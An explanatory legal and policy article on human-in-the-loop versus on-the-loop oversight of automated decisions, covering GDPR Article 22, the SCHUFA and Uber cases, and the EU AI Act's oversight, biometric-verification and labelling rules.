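# Human-in-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop AI: where regulators require a person to decide, and why

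## Human in, on and out of the loop: what the terms mean

Three terms usually describe a person's role when an organisation uses artificial intelligence (AI) to make or recommend decisions. With a human in the loop, the AI's output takes no effect until a person approves it or makes the decision. With a human on the loop, the system acts by default while a person watches and can stop or change what it does. With a human out of the loop, the system decides and acts without anyone being involved in the individual decision. Legislators often prefer the broader term "human oversight", meaning a person's power to understand, monitor, override or stop an AI system. This can cover both someone who signs off every decision and someone who glances at a dashboard, so a legal duty of human oversight does not by itself determine which arrangement an organisation must adopt.

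### One loan application, four arrangements

Suppose someone with two part-time jobs applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's scoring software counts only one of the two salaries and wrongly rates the applicant as unable to afford the repayments.

If the bank keeps a person in the loop, the rating goes to a credit officer as a recommendation. The applicant has no decision until the officer signs the refusal or overrules it, so if the officer is off sick for a week and nobody covers, the applicant waits a week. The officer will catch the mistake before it does any harm if they compare the payslips with the income figure on the screen. If they sign without comparing them, the applicant gets the same wrong refusal the software would have sent, but later and with a person's signature.

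With a person on the loop, the software issues the refusal itself. Suppose the bank holds each decision for an hour, during which an officer at a dashboard can stop it. If the officer is on sick leave, the effect is now the opposite, because the refusal goes out when the hour ends. Even an officer who is at work has to notice this case among the day's decisions, so the applicant's chances depend on whether anything in the file draws attention to it.

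If the person is taken out of the loop, the refusal arrives in seconds and nobody at the bank has seen the file. The mistake then lasts until someone finds it some other way. An audit some months later might show that the software refuses people with two employers unusually often, and the bank might repair the software, but the applicant would still not have the loan.

Several laws that people describe as "human in the loop" require only a fourth arrangement, review on request. The software rejects a loan application, the refusal takes effect at once, and a person reconsiders it only if the applicant asks. The applicant therefore has to know that review is available, suspect that something went wrong, and manage without the money in the meantime. Review on request is also unlikely to catch loans granted by mistake. If the software counts one salary twice and grants a loan that the applicant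 cannot repay, the applicant has little reason to complain. A credit officer who must approve every loan has the chance to catch either kind of mistake.

### From the cockpit to AI policy

The "loop" in these phrases comes from control engineering. A closed loop is a system that measures its own results and uses them to correct what it does next, as a thermostat does when it compares a room's temperature with the setting and switches the heating on or off. In an aircraft under manual control, the pilot does the comparing. McRuer and Krendel's *The Man-Machine System Concept* (1962) described a closed-loop system consisting of a machine and "an actively participating human operator". Their report for NATO's aerospace research advisory group, *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (1974), treated the pilot as "a dynamic control component", with a gain and a time delay that an engineer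 could put into equations alongside those of the aircraft. The human in this kind of loop makes the corrections rather than supervising a machine that makes them, so the correcting stops if the pilot lets go of the stick.

Computers then took over part of that job. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and examined how the operator's control varied with the degree of automation. The operator's new role was called supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) reported a US National Research Council workshop's definition of the role, in which human operators set the initial conditions, monitor, make occasional adjustments and receive information from a computer "that itself closes a control loop". This moves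 the person outside the circuit. Sheridan and Hennessy worried about how little was known of this role. They called their own profession "neophytes" at designing for it, and observed that government and industry were adopting the technology whether or not the science was ready. They also warned that supervisory control reduces manual work but still depends on human decisions, and so remains exposed to human error.

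The "on" in "on the loop" came from military planners. The United States Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) lists among its assumptions the "supervisory control ('man on the loop')" of unmanned aircraft, pairing the engineers' term with the one now familiar from policy. The planners wanted this kind of control because they expected one pilot to direct many aircraft at once, and they expected aircraft that could perceive a situation and act with little human input to shorten decision times greatly. They left it to policy, law and doctrine to determine how much human input each mission would require.

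*Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic that argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, defined all three categories. In-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force only on a human command. On-the-loop weapons do so under the oversight of an operator who can override them. Out-of-the-loop weapons do so without any human input or interaction. In a qualification that matters well beyond weapons, the report also counted an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if its supervision was so limited that the weapon was effectively out of the loop.

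The terms had entered general AI policy in Europe by 2019, when an expert group advising the European Commission published ethics guidelines for AI. The summary on the Commission's *Ethics guidelines trustworthy AI* page lists human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and "human-in-command" approaches as ways to achieve proper oversight. The Spanish government's open data portal still uses all three terms and cautions that they are not equivalent (datos.gob.es, 2026).

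Writers on AI define these terms inconsistently. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) keeps fairly close to the engineering sense, with people in the loop when they are actively integrated into the system's operation and on the loop when they mainly supervise and intervene only when necessary. An academic editorial, *Humans in the loop*, defines the phrase as any design that integrates "human oversight, intervention, and collaboration" into automated decision-making, which would include an officer who monitors a dashboard as well as one who signs each decision. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, build risk into the definitions, assigning a person in the loop to high- or medium-risk systems and a person on the loop to low-risk ones. That is a view about when an organisation ought to use each arrangement, and it leaves no name for someone who only monitors a high-risk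 system. They define human-in-command as ultimate human authority over the system, but their example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI's safety predictions in a clinical trial, and most people would call that researcher a human in the loop. In machine learning, the phrase can even mean a worker who labels training examples and has no part in any decision about a person.

### A causal test

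In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose defining the terms by what the person causes rather than where the person stands. A person is in the loop of a decision process if and only if no run of the process can effectively generate a decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process generates decisions by default without that person's help, but the person can intervene to prevent, modify or override a decision or the process itself. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. McRuer and Krendel had already assumed something close to the in-the-loop definition in their engineering work, since an aircraft under manual control does not correct itself when the pilot lets go.

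One simple way to apply the test is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. In the loan example, the application stays undecided if the officer is in the loop, but is refused if the officer is on the loop. This difference is easy to miss on a sliding scale. In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens published a well-known ranking of levels of automation. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between these two levels, because silence blocks the action at level 5 and permits it at level 6.

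Under the causal test, a credit officer who receives 400 recommended refusals in a month and signs all 400 is still in the loop, because none of them would have gone out without a signature. Baum and Laux say directly that where an output needs a person's endorsement to take effect, the endorsement is a gate, however routine it has become. The officer at the dashboard who stops nothing all month makes no causal difference to any of that month's decisions, but stays on the loop so long as a faulty decision would have prompted a successful intervention. When this officer does step in, the intervention becomes a necessary cause of that one outcome, which is why the two jobs can feel alike to the people doing them.

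A person can therefore be in the loop without having examined the case. Two failures in particular can make the role worthless. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong, and rubber-stamping is approving a machine's output without examining it. They often occur together, but not always. An officer with automation bias might read the whole loan file, notice the second payslip and decide that the software must have left it out for some reason. An officer who rubber-stamps never sees the payslip, perhaps because there are sixty more files to clear that morning, and may not trust the software at all. Extra time per file would help the second officer more than the first. Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who supported autonomous weapons, also saw rubber-stamping as a danger. Human Rights Watch quoted him as saying that oversight would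 fail if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp to approve an engagement".

For this reason Baum and Laux distinguish a person's causal position from human oversight, which they treat as a standard that someone has to meet. They define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system, and in a position to intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks that the AI creates. They place this role on the loop, and read the oversight requirement in Article 14 of the EU AI Act in that sense. A trained and attentive monitor may then protect loan applicants better than an officer who must sign every decision but doesn't read the files. This seems right as a point about concepts, but it does not show that monitors do better in practice, and Baum and Laux point out that monitoring demands sustained vigilance without the engagement that comes from taking part. Their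 definition is also narrower than ordinary legal usage, in which an officer who properly examines each file before signing would surely count as exercising oversight. They would reply that such an officer has two conflicting roles, as a working part of the process and as a check on it. They suggest having a second, independent person review the overall pattern of decisions, or designing the system to show the officer when their judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

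Being on the loop also covers several jobs, depending on when the person can act. Baum and Laux call the role synchronous when the person can intervene before a particular decision takes effect, as the officer with the one-hour hold can. It is asynchronous when the person reviews logs or audits afterwards and changes how the system behaves in future. It is anticipatory when the person sets limits in advance and revises them based on the results, for example by barring the software from refusing anyone whose file shows a second employer. Their example is a car's emergency braking, which happens too fast for anyone to correct in the moment, though a person can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. For the loan applicant, an audit three months later is little different from no review at all. Under the usual three-way definition, that loan decision was out of the loop, but Baum and Laux would say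 the auditor was on the loop.

Review on request does not fit any of these categories. The reviewer acts after the refusal has taken effect, so the review is not synchronous, and it concerns that one decision rather than the system's future behaviour. The original refusal required no human input, and no one was in a position to stop it before it went out. In causal terms, a statute that provides only for review on request lets a machine decide and allows an appeal afterwards.

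Some cases are hard to classify. Baum and Laux classify decisions that an organisation releases only after a person has reviewed the batch as on the loop with a delay. But if nothing can be released before the review, the reviewer seems to belong in the loop under their own rule about mandatory sign-off. The classification also depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. A bank might let its software approve small loans alone, send every recommended refusal to an officer and set interest rates by a formula that a manager can override. It would then have a person in the loop for refusals, on the loop for interest rates and nobody in the loop for small approvals, so there is no single answer to whether its lending system "has a human in the loop". It can also be unclear when a decision is made. If officers nearly always follow the software's score, one could say that the decision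 was made when the software produced the score or when the officer signed. Baum and Laux regard that as a separate question of legal interpretation, which their test can help to frame but cannot settle.

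## The EU's restriction on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a machine makes about a person without meaningful human involvement. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the rule to a 1978 French law, which barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. An EU directive generalised the rule in 1995. The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, kept the rule and added explicit references to profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate such things as a person's work, finances, health or reliability.

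Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that this is a prohibition in principle, so a bank that automates its refusals can breach it even if no applicant has invoked the right. European data protection authorities had taken the same view in guidelines of 2017.

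### When the prohibition applies

The restriction applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU reads the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, such as a credit score.

Most disputes are about the word "solely". Companies could easily avoid the restriction if it were enough for an employee to click to approve each decision. The 2017 guidelines therefore require meaningful human involvement, "not a token review", as Rijo quotes them. The reviewer needs the authority and the competence to change the outcome. In March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority proposed going a little further in draft guidance. Reviewers would have to hold real authority to overrule the algorithm and use that authority when the case warrants it, according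 to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

In the loan example, refusals would still fall under Article 22 if a credit officer signed them without opening the files. The same is probably true if an officer watches a dashboard during the one-hour hold but never looks at the file, since it is hard to see how a regulator could call this meaningful involvement in the decision. For most individual cases, the article would treat a human on the loop much like a human out of the loop.

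A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or contractual status, such as the cancellation of a contract or the refusal of a social benefit. "Similarly significant" is vaguer. The GDPR's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Most targeted advertising falls below the threshold. Even a simple rule that closes an account below a certain rating can meet all three conditions, whether or not anyone would call the software AI.

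### The exceptions, and what remains of the human role

A company may still let software decide alone if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Stricter limits apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. According to the CJEU, any national law that authorises automated decisions must provide the same minimum protections, and must also oblige companies to use sound statistical methods, correct inaccurate data and prevent discrimination.

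By default, Article 22 requires a person with real power over the outcome to take part before the decision is made. If an exception applies, software may make the decision, and the person affected gets a review only on request. This is much weaker protection, especially for people who don't know they have that right. PPC Land reports that in a survey by the Dutch authority, nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for human intervention.

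The GDPR also requires companies to disclose that they make automated decisions and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the CJEU held, in another case Rijo describes, that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must submit its claim to the authority or court and cannot simply withhold the information. The explanation helps people contest decisions such as a refused loan. The applicant with two employers can hardly tell a reviewer what went wrong without knowing that the software counted only one salary.

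### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells lenders and other businesses information on whether people are likely to pay what they owe. It scores a person by assuming that they will behave as people with similar characteristics have. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

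The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. OQ then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU ruled that it could, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

The Court of Justice reached this conclusion by taking the conditions of Article 22 one at a time. A score can be a decision because the concept is broad. It rests solely on automated processing because software calculates it. It has a significant effect because lenders act on it. On this last condition, the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score was low. The Court of Justice looked for human involvement only in the calculation of the score, where there was none, and treated the actions of the bank's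 employees as evidence of the score's effect.

The court's main reason was that the alternative would leave a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to OQ, and the bank would be unable to explain it because a lender generally does not have that information.

A bank officer's signature alone therefore doesn't take the score outside Article 22. The officer is still in the loop by Baum and Laux's causal test, but the CJEU's test is how much weight the officer gives the score. If the officer also weighs payslips, savings and the applicant's own explanation, the score may fall outside the article, but it stays inside if the officer refuses nearly everyone with a low score. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* points out the odd result that a scoring company's legal duties now depend mainly on how its customers behave.

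The court considered what would follow if the bank's own refusal were solely automated, but did not rule that it was. It also did not say how often a lender has to follow scores before it "draws strongly" on them. Frequent agreement between officers' decisions and the scores is ambiguous evidence of reliance, because officers who read every file might also refuse most low scorers if the scores were accurate. To tell reliance from independent review, a regulator would need to know what the officers looked at and what they did when the file and the score supported different decisions.

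The CJEU also did not decide whether SCHUFA had broken the law. The Wiesbaden court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's case, whether an exception applied, and whether SCHUFA had met the conditions attached to it. That court had already expressed serious doubts about the German statute on scoring, which regulated the use of scores but not their production.

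The ruling concerned a scoring company separate from the lender. When a bank calculates its own scores, no outside company is involved, so a dispute about its refusals would more likely depend on the quality of its officers' review. Dutch courts judged this kind of review in a series of cases about Uber, the ride-hailing company.

### Two reviewers in Krakow

In October 2020 the App Drivers & Couriers Union challenged Uber's dismissal of drivers in Britain and Portugal before the Amsterdam District Court. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports one judgment in the drivers' favour. Another judgment, in March 2021, concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently closed for alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021* case summary, Uber said that it closed an account only if two employees of its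 risk team agreed. The district court accepted that people had been involved.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view on 4 April 2023. *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes the process. Software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud. Under Uber's protocols, two members of the risk team then made the final decision and had to consider facts beyond the software's output. But Uber did not explain to the court how either of them had influenced the outcome for three of the drivers, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers or let them give their side.

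According to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary, the reviewers worked in Krakow, and the court had no examples or figures for cases in which they had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", in the translation by Fountain Court, the London chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' side. It therefore treated these three closures as solely automated.

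The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber had held a personal interview with this driver before closing the account, and the court thought this made real human intervention plausible enough. The formal procedure was the same for all four drivers, so the interview made the difference. This is a fairly low bar, because an interview shows that a person took part but not that the person was ready to overrule the software.

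Because the fourth driver had been interviewed, the court also rejected that driver's request for an explanation. It held that the GDPR's right to an explanation covers only solely automated decisions, and ordered disclosure for the other three drivers. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), Ljubiša Metikoš, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, argued that people also need an explanation when a human makes the final decision but an algorithm plays a crucial part in it. He noted that the Austrian authority had granted one in such a case in 2020. Under the Dutch reading, companies have a second reason to add a person to the process, because doing so can remove the duty to explain as well as the prohibition.

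Where the duty did apply, the court required Uber to give drivers enough detail to understand the reasons for the decision, including the factors considered and their weight at an aggregated level. It rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything. Uber did not fully comply and incurred a penalty of 584,000 euros in October 2023, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

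### The 825 million euro fine

The largest penalty so far under Article 22 concerned simpler facts. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, announced that it had fined Uber 824,990,000 euros. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which a French human rights organisation took to France's regulator in 2020. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

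The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, covers events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated accounts whose ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The Dutch authority found that these deactivations were prohibited automated decisions and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. It accepted that Uber had since stopped both violations.

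Sterling reviewed the decision, dated 17 August, for the Reuters article *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The drivers' suspected frauds included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips they did not intend to complete.

The authority's finding against Uber rested on the "complete absence of human intervention", not on poor work by reviewers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator, which cooperated in the investigation. The decision is therefore less informative than the 2023 judgment about how good a review has to be, but more informative about when it must happen. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." A chance to complain afterwards was not enough, even for a suspension that might be temporary.

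Uber disputes much of this. In a statement printed in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026), the company said the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" and that its current process includes human review and a chance to appeal. It told Sterling that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it did not permanently close those accounts without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. The last claim contradicts the authority's finding about drivers with low ratings.

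Uber's claim about permanent closures for fraud is consistent with the fine, which for fraud covers only temporary suspensions. But Uber also relied on human review of fraud closures in the Amsterdam litigation, where the appeal court found that review little more than symbolic for three of four drivers. Together, the two cases suggest that some drivers lost their income first through a decision by software alone, and then through a software decision that two people merely signed.

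Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That number covers only one year of the period and leaves out fraud suspensions, so it is a poor measure of how many people the practice affected. The authority has not published a total. It based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, which was about 44.5 billion euros in 2025, and PPC Land calculates that the fine is roughly 46% of the legal maximum.

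Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board recorded in October 2026 that there was no final court decision, so the amount could well change. Uber is also contesting two earlier Dutch fines, of 10 million and 290 million euros, that arose from the same French complaints. An analysis cited by PPC Land found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the 7.1 billion euros in GDPR fines announced to date. In 2026, the foundation WIE International brought a collective claim against Uber that relies on Article 22, and the digital-rights group that helped the French drivers obtain their data says it is preparing one too.

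### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

Regulators have been enforcing Article 22 of the GDPR more heavily, but the European Commission has proposed to loosen it. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, published on 19 November 2025, which would amend the GDPR and other laws. It is separate from the AI omnibus regulation, which is already in force and amends the EU AI Act. According to PPC Land, the proposal would change Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which a company may make decisions solely by automated means. The article would also state that a company may do so even if a human could have made the decision.

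The second change probably matters more, because it would loosen the exception for contracts. That exception now requires the automated decision to be "necessary", and a bank that employs credit officers has some difficulty explaining why its software needed to refuse an applicant alone. Under the proposed wording, employing those officers would not count against the bank. Many more companies could then rely on the exception, and more of the people affected would get human review only on request after the decision, whereas now they can expect a person to take part before it is made.

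PPC Land suggests that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under this text. That is plausible for the automated suspensions, though Uber would still have had to show that suspending drivers was necessary for its contracts with them, and offer human review to drivers who asked for it. The finding that Uber gave drivers too little information is based on a different article of the GDPR.

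The change was still a proposal in August 2026, and Rijo, writing in October, describes the existing Article 22 as current law. The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, has already replaced its version of the article with a more permissive one.

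## The EU AI Act's human oversight requirement

While Article 22 of the GDPR regulates decisions about people, the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI systems and sets special duties for those it classifies as high-risk. A system is high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, or if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an independent safety assessment under other EU law. Article 14 requires the provider, the organisation that develops a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign people who are able to oversee it. A 2026 amendment postponed both duties to December 2027 at the earliest.

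Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's draft guidelines as saying that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high ...". According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's reason is that a reviewer cannot change the purpose and area for which the provider intends the system. Under the GDPR, a company can remove a decision from the scope of Article 22 by giving a person a meaningful part in it, whereas under the AI Act having such a person is only one of the conditions for using the system lawfully.

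### What the provider must build

Suppose a software company sells a CV-screening tool to a retailer. The tool scores each of the retailer's 2,000 applications and recommends 100 people for interview. Nobody has noticed that the tool cannot read two-column CVs. It records no work history for those applicants and therefore gives them low scores.

The current text of the law, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the software company to design the tool, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the company has met the Act's other requirements. It must cover foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose, so the company should consider, for example, that a manager might use old CV scores to choose whom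 to dismiss.

How much oversight the tool needs depends on its risks, autonomy and context of use. The software company can build oversight measures into the tool, where technically feasible, or specify measures for the retailer to carry out. For example, it might display the extracted work history beside the original CV and tell the retailer to check a sample of low-scoring applications every week. The Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 73*) adds that, where appropriate, the system should have built-in constraints that it cannot override and should respond to its human operator.

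Article 14 then lists what the tool must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The overseer must be able to understand the tool's capacities and limitations and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies. A recruiter who knows that unusual layouts cause errors and sees 150 applicants with no work history has a good chance of finding the fault. The overseer must also be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 40 might mean that an applicant lacks experience or that the tool failed to find any, and the recruiter needs a way to tell which.

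The overseer must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. For the CV tool, a safe state might mean that applications it has not yet scored wait in a queue rather than being rejected.

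The item on automation bias requires only that the provider enable the overseer to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system. An overseer who is aware of this tendency may still give in to it, and a provider could argue that a training module and an on-screen warning are enough. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, goes further in its non-binding guide to Article 14, recommending that the provider add a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The deployer would use it in testing and training to see whether staff notice. With the CV tool, this could mean giving a plainly qualified applicant a very low score and recording whether the recruiter corrects it. AESIA would confine this mode to test environments because a planted error in live use could lead to a real mistake.

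### Whom the deployer must assign

The retailer has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system to assess them. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Article 26 otherwise lets the retailer organise its own staff, and does not set a number of recruiters or a minimum time per CV.

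The retailer would probably comply if two trained recruiters could see every application, restore anyone the tool had scored badly and pause the tool when something looked wrong. The following arrangements are more doubtful:

- The tool shows only the top 100 applicants and deletes the rest. The recruiters cannot override a low score that they cannot see, so the software company has failed to meet Article 14 however good the retailer's staff are.
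- The tool shows everything, but the retailer assigns a trainee who needs head office's permission to restore an applicant. The trainee lacks authority, and the breach is the retailer's.
- An experienced recruiter has full authority but only four hours to check all 2,000 CVs, or about seven seconds each. "Necessary support" plausibly includes enough time, but the retailer could point out that the Act sets no minimum.
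- The recruiter has time, training and authority, and agrees with every recommendation the tool makes. This alone is probably not a breach. Articles 14 and 26 concern what the overseer is able to do, and a regulator would need other evidence, such as the results of a forced-error test, to show that the recruiter was rubber-stamping.

### Does the Act require a human in the loop?

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act do not generally require a person to approve a high-risk system's output before it takes effect, although many commentators say the Act requires a "human in the loop". McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, writes that most new AI governance requires one and calls this a crucial part of how the Act governs high-risk systems. The person McClune describes has the competence, training and authority that Article 26 requires.

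The wording of Article 14 suggests that its drafters also had in mind systems that act without a person approving each output. An overseer can only "reverse" an output that already exists and has probably taken effect. A stop button is mainly useful for a system that would otherwise keep running. The clause on automation bias applies "in particular" to systems that advise human decision-makers, which implies that Article 14 also covers systems that don't.

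Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone on the loop. On their view, a mandatory click on "approve" does not make a system "effectively overseen". They say Article 14 may therefore protect people better than Article 22 of the GDPR, whose wording covers only whether a human was present in the decision.

The first half of this argument is persuasive. If the retailer's recruiter had to approve every rejection but could not see the CVs, the tool would have a human in the loop but still fail Article 14. The comparison with the GDPR is less convincing, because European regulators and courts already read Article 22 as requiring meaningful involvement. Baum and Laux also say they are not trying to explain the Act's own terms, so their definition cannot show that an approver doesn't legally count as an overseer. The Act's clause on automation bias applies in particular to systems that make recommendations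 to people who decide. The Act seems to allow either arrangement, as long as someone can oversee the system effectively.

AESIA recommends nearly the opposite. It says that high-risk uses usually need a person to validate each action, even at high volume, and that a human on the loop is "not particularly recommended" because harm to fundamental rights may be hard to reverse. In one of its examples, a doctor must validate or adjust each dose that a smart insulin pump proposes before the patient takes it. In another, a public official must approve the amount of aid that software proposes for a family.

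This disagreement is partly about words. AESIA defines a human on the loop as someone who intervenes after the action, so its objection does not apply to a monitor who can stop a decision during a one-hour hold. AESIA also leaves the choice of arrangement to the deployer, and its guide has no legal force. But AESIA's insulin example shows a limit to the on-the-loop reading. Oversight must be commensurate with the risk, and if a wrong dose could kill the patient within hours, anything less than prior approval seems inadequate. In such cases, Article 14 may require a human in the loop even though it does not use the phrase.

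In hiring, the requirement for a person to decide is more likely to come from the GDPR than from the AI Act. If the retailer let the tool send rejections itself while a recruiter monitored a dashboard, it might satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR, unless an exception applied. Article 26 of the AI Act expressly leaves such other duties in place. EU law therefore often requires a human in the loop for CV screening. Many systems that help run an electricity network can also be high-risk, but they make no decisions about individuals, so Article 22 does not apply and a competent monitor with a stop control could suffice.

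### Two people must confirm a biometric match

Article 14 requires human approval in one case, remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on such an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

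If a stadium lawfully uses such a system and it identifies a visitor as someone banned from matches, the stadium may not turn the visitor away until two people have each checked the identification. This puts two humans in the loop. The word "separately" matters because a second checker who only reads the first one's conclusion adds little. Uber's fraud team in Krakow also had two reviewers, but the Amsterdam appeal court found their work little more than symbolic. The rule doesn't help when the system fails to identify a banned visitor, because the stadium then takes no action that anyone would need to confirm.

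The two-person rule has a broad exception. It does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Legislators can therefore remove the second checker in some of the cases where a mistake would do the most harm, because a false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

Article 26 still requires some human involvement when police run the identification on recorded material. They may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. To search for a particular suspect or convicted person, they also need authorisation from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to judicial review. They must request it in advance or within 48 hours, except when they are first identifying a potential suspect from objective,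 verifiable facts. If the authority refuses, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. The authority approves the use of the system but does not check whether the system has identified the right person.

### AI-written text: review it or label it

Article 50 makes human review optional. Since 2 August 2026, deployers have had to label text that AI generated or manipulated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They can omit the label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

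The European Commission (2026) explained the rule in guidelines that July. The duty covers a weather service's storm warning on social media and an AI-written summary of a news article about a town council's decision, but not a fantasy novel. Human review means someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines the substance, including at least the facts. Editorial control means a responsible editor actually exercises the power to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds.

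Neither a spell-check nor a cursory approval counts as human review. A publisher also doesn't qualify for the exception to the labelling requirement if a second AI system edits the articles and a person then corrects only the grammar. If an AI system makes any substantive change after the editor signs off, the exception no longer applies, and the publisher would have to label the text or, presumably, send it back to the editor. An emergency agency can issue an AI-written safety warning without a label if an official approves it first and the agency takes responsibility. The Commission also wants readers to be able to find the identity and contact details of whoever holds that responsibility easily.

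This account of good review is more detailed than anything in Article 14, but it applies only to text. An editor who spends a day checking a deepfake video must still disclose that it is one, although the disclosure can be less obtrusive if the video is evidently satire or art. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Enforcement could be difficult because an unlabelled article looks the same whether or not an editor checked the facts, so an authority would have to ask the publisher for evidence.

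### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the AI omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists the new dates. Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit, must comply from 2 December 2027. Systems built into products such as medical devices and toys have until 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

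For many systems the practical delay will be longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the EU market before the December 2027 deadline come under the new duties only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. If the software company released its CV tool in November 2027 and never substantially changed it, the retailer could keep using it without the Article 14 safeguards. Most companies update their software often, so the length of the delay may depend largely on which updates count as substantial. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them.

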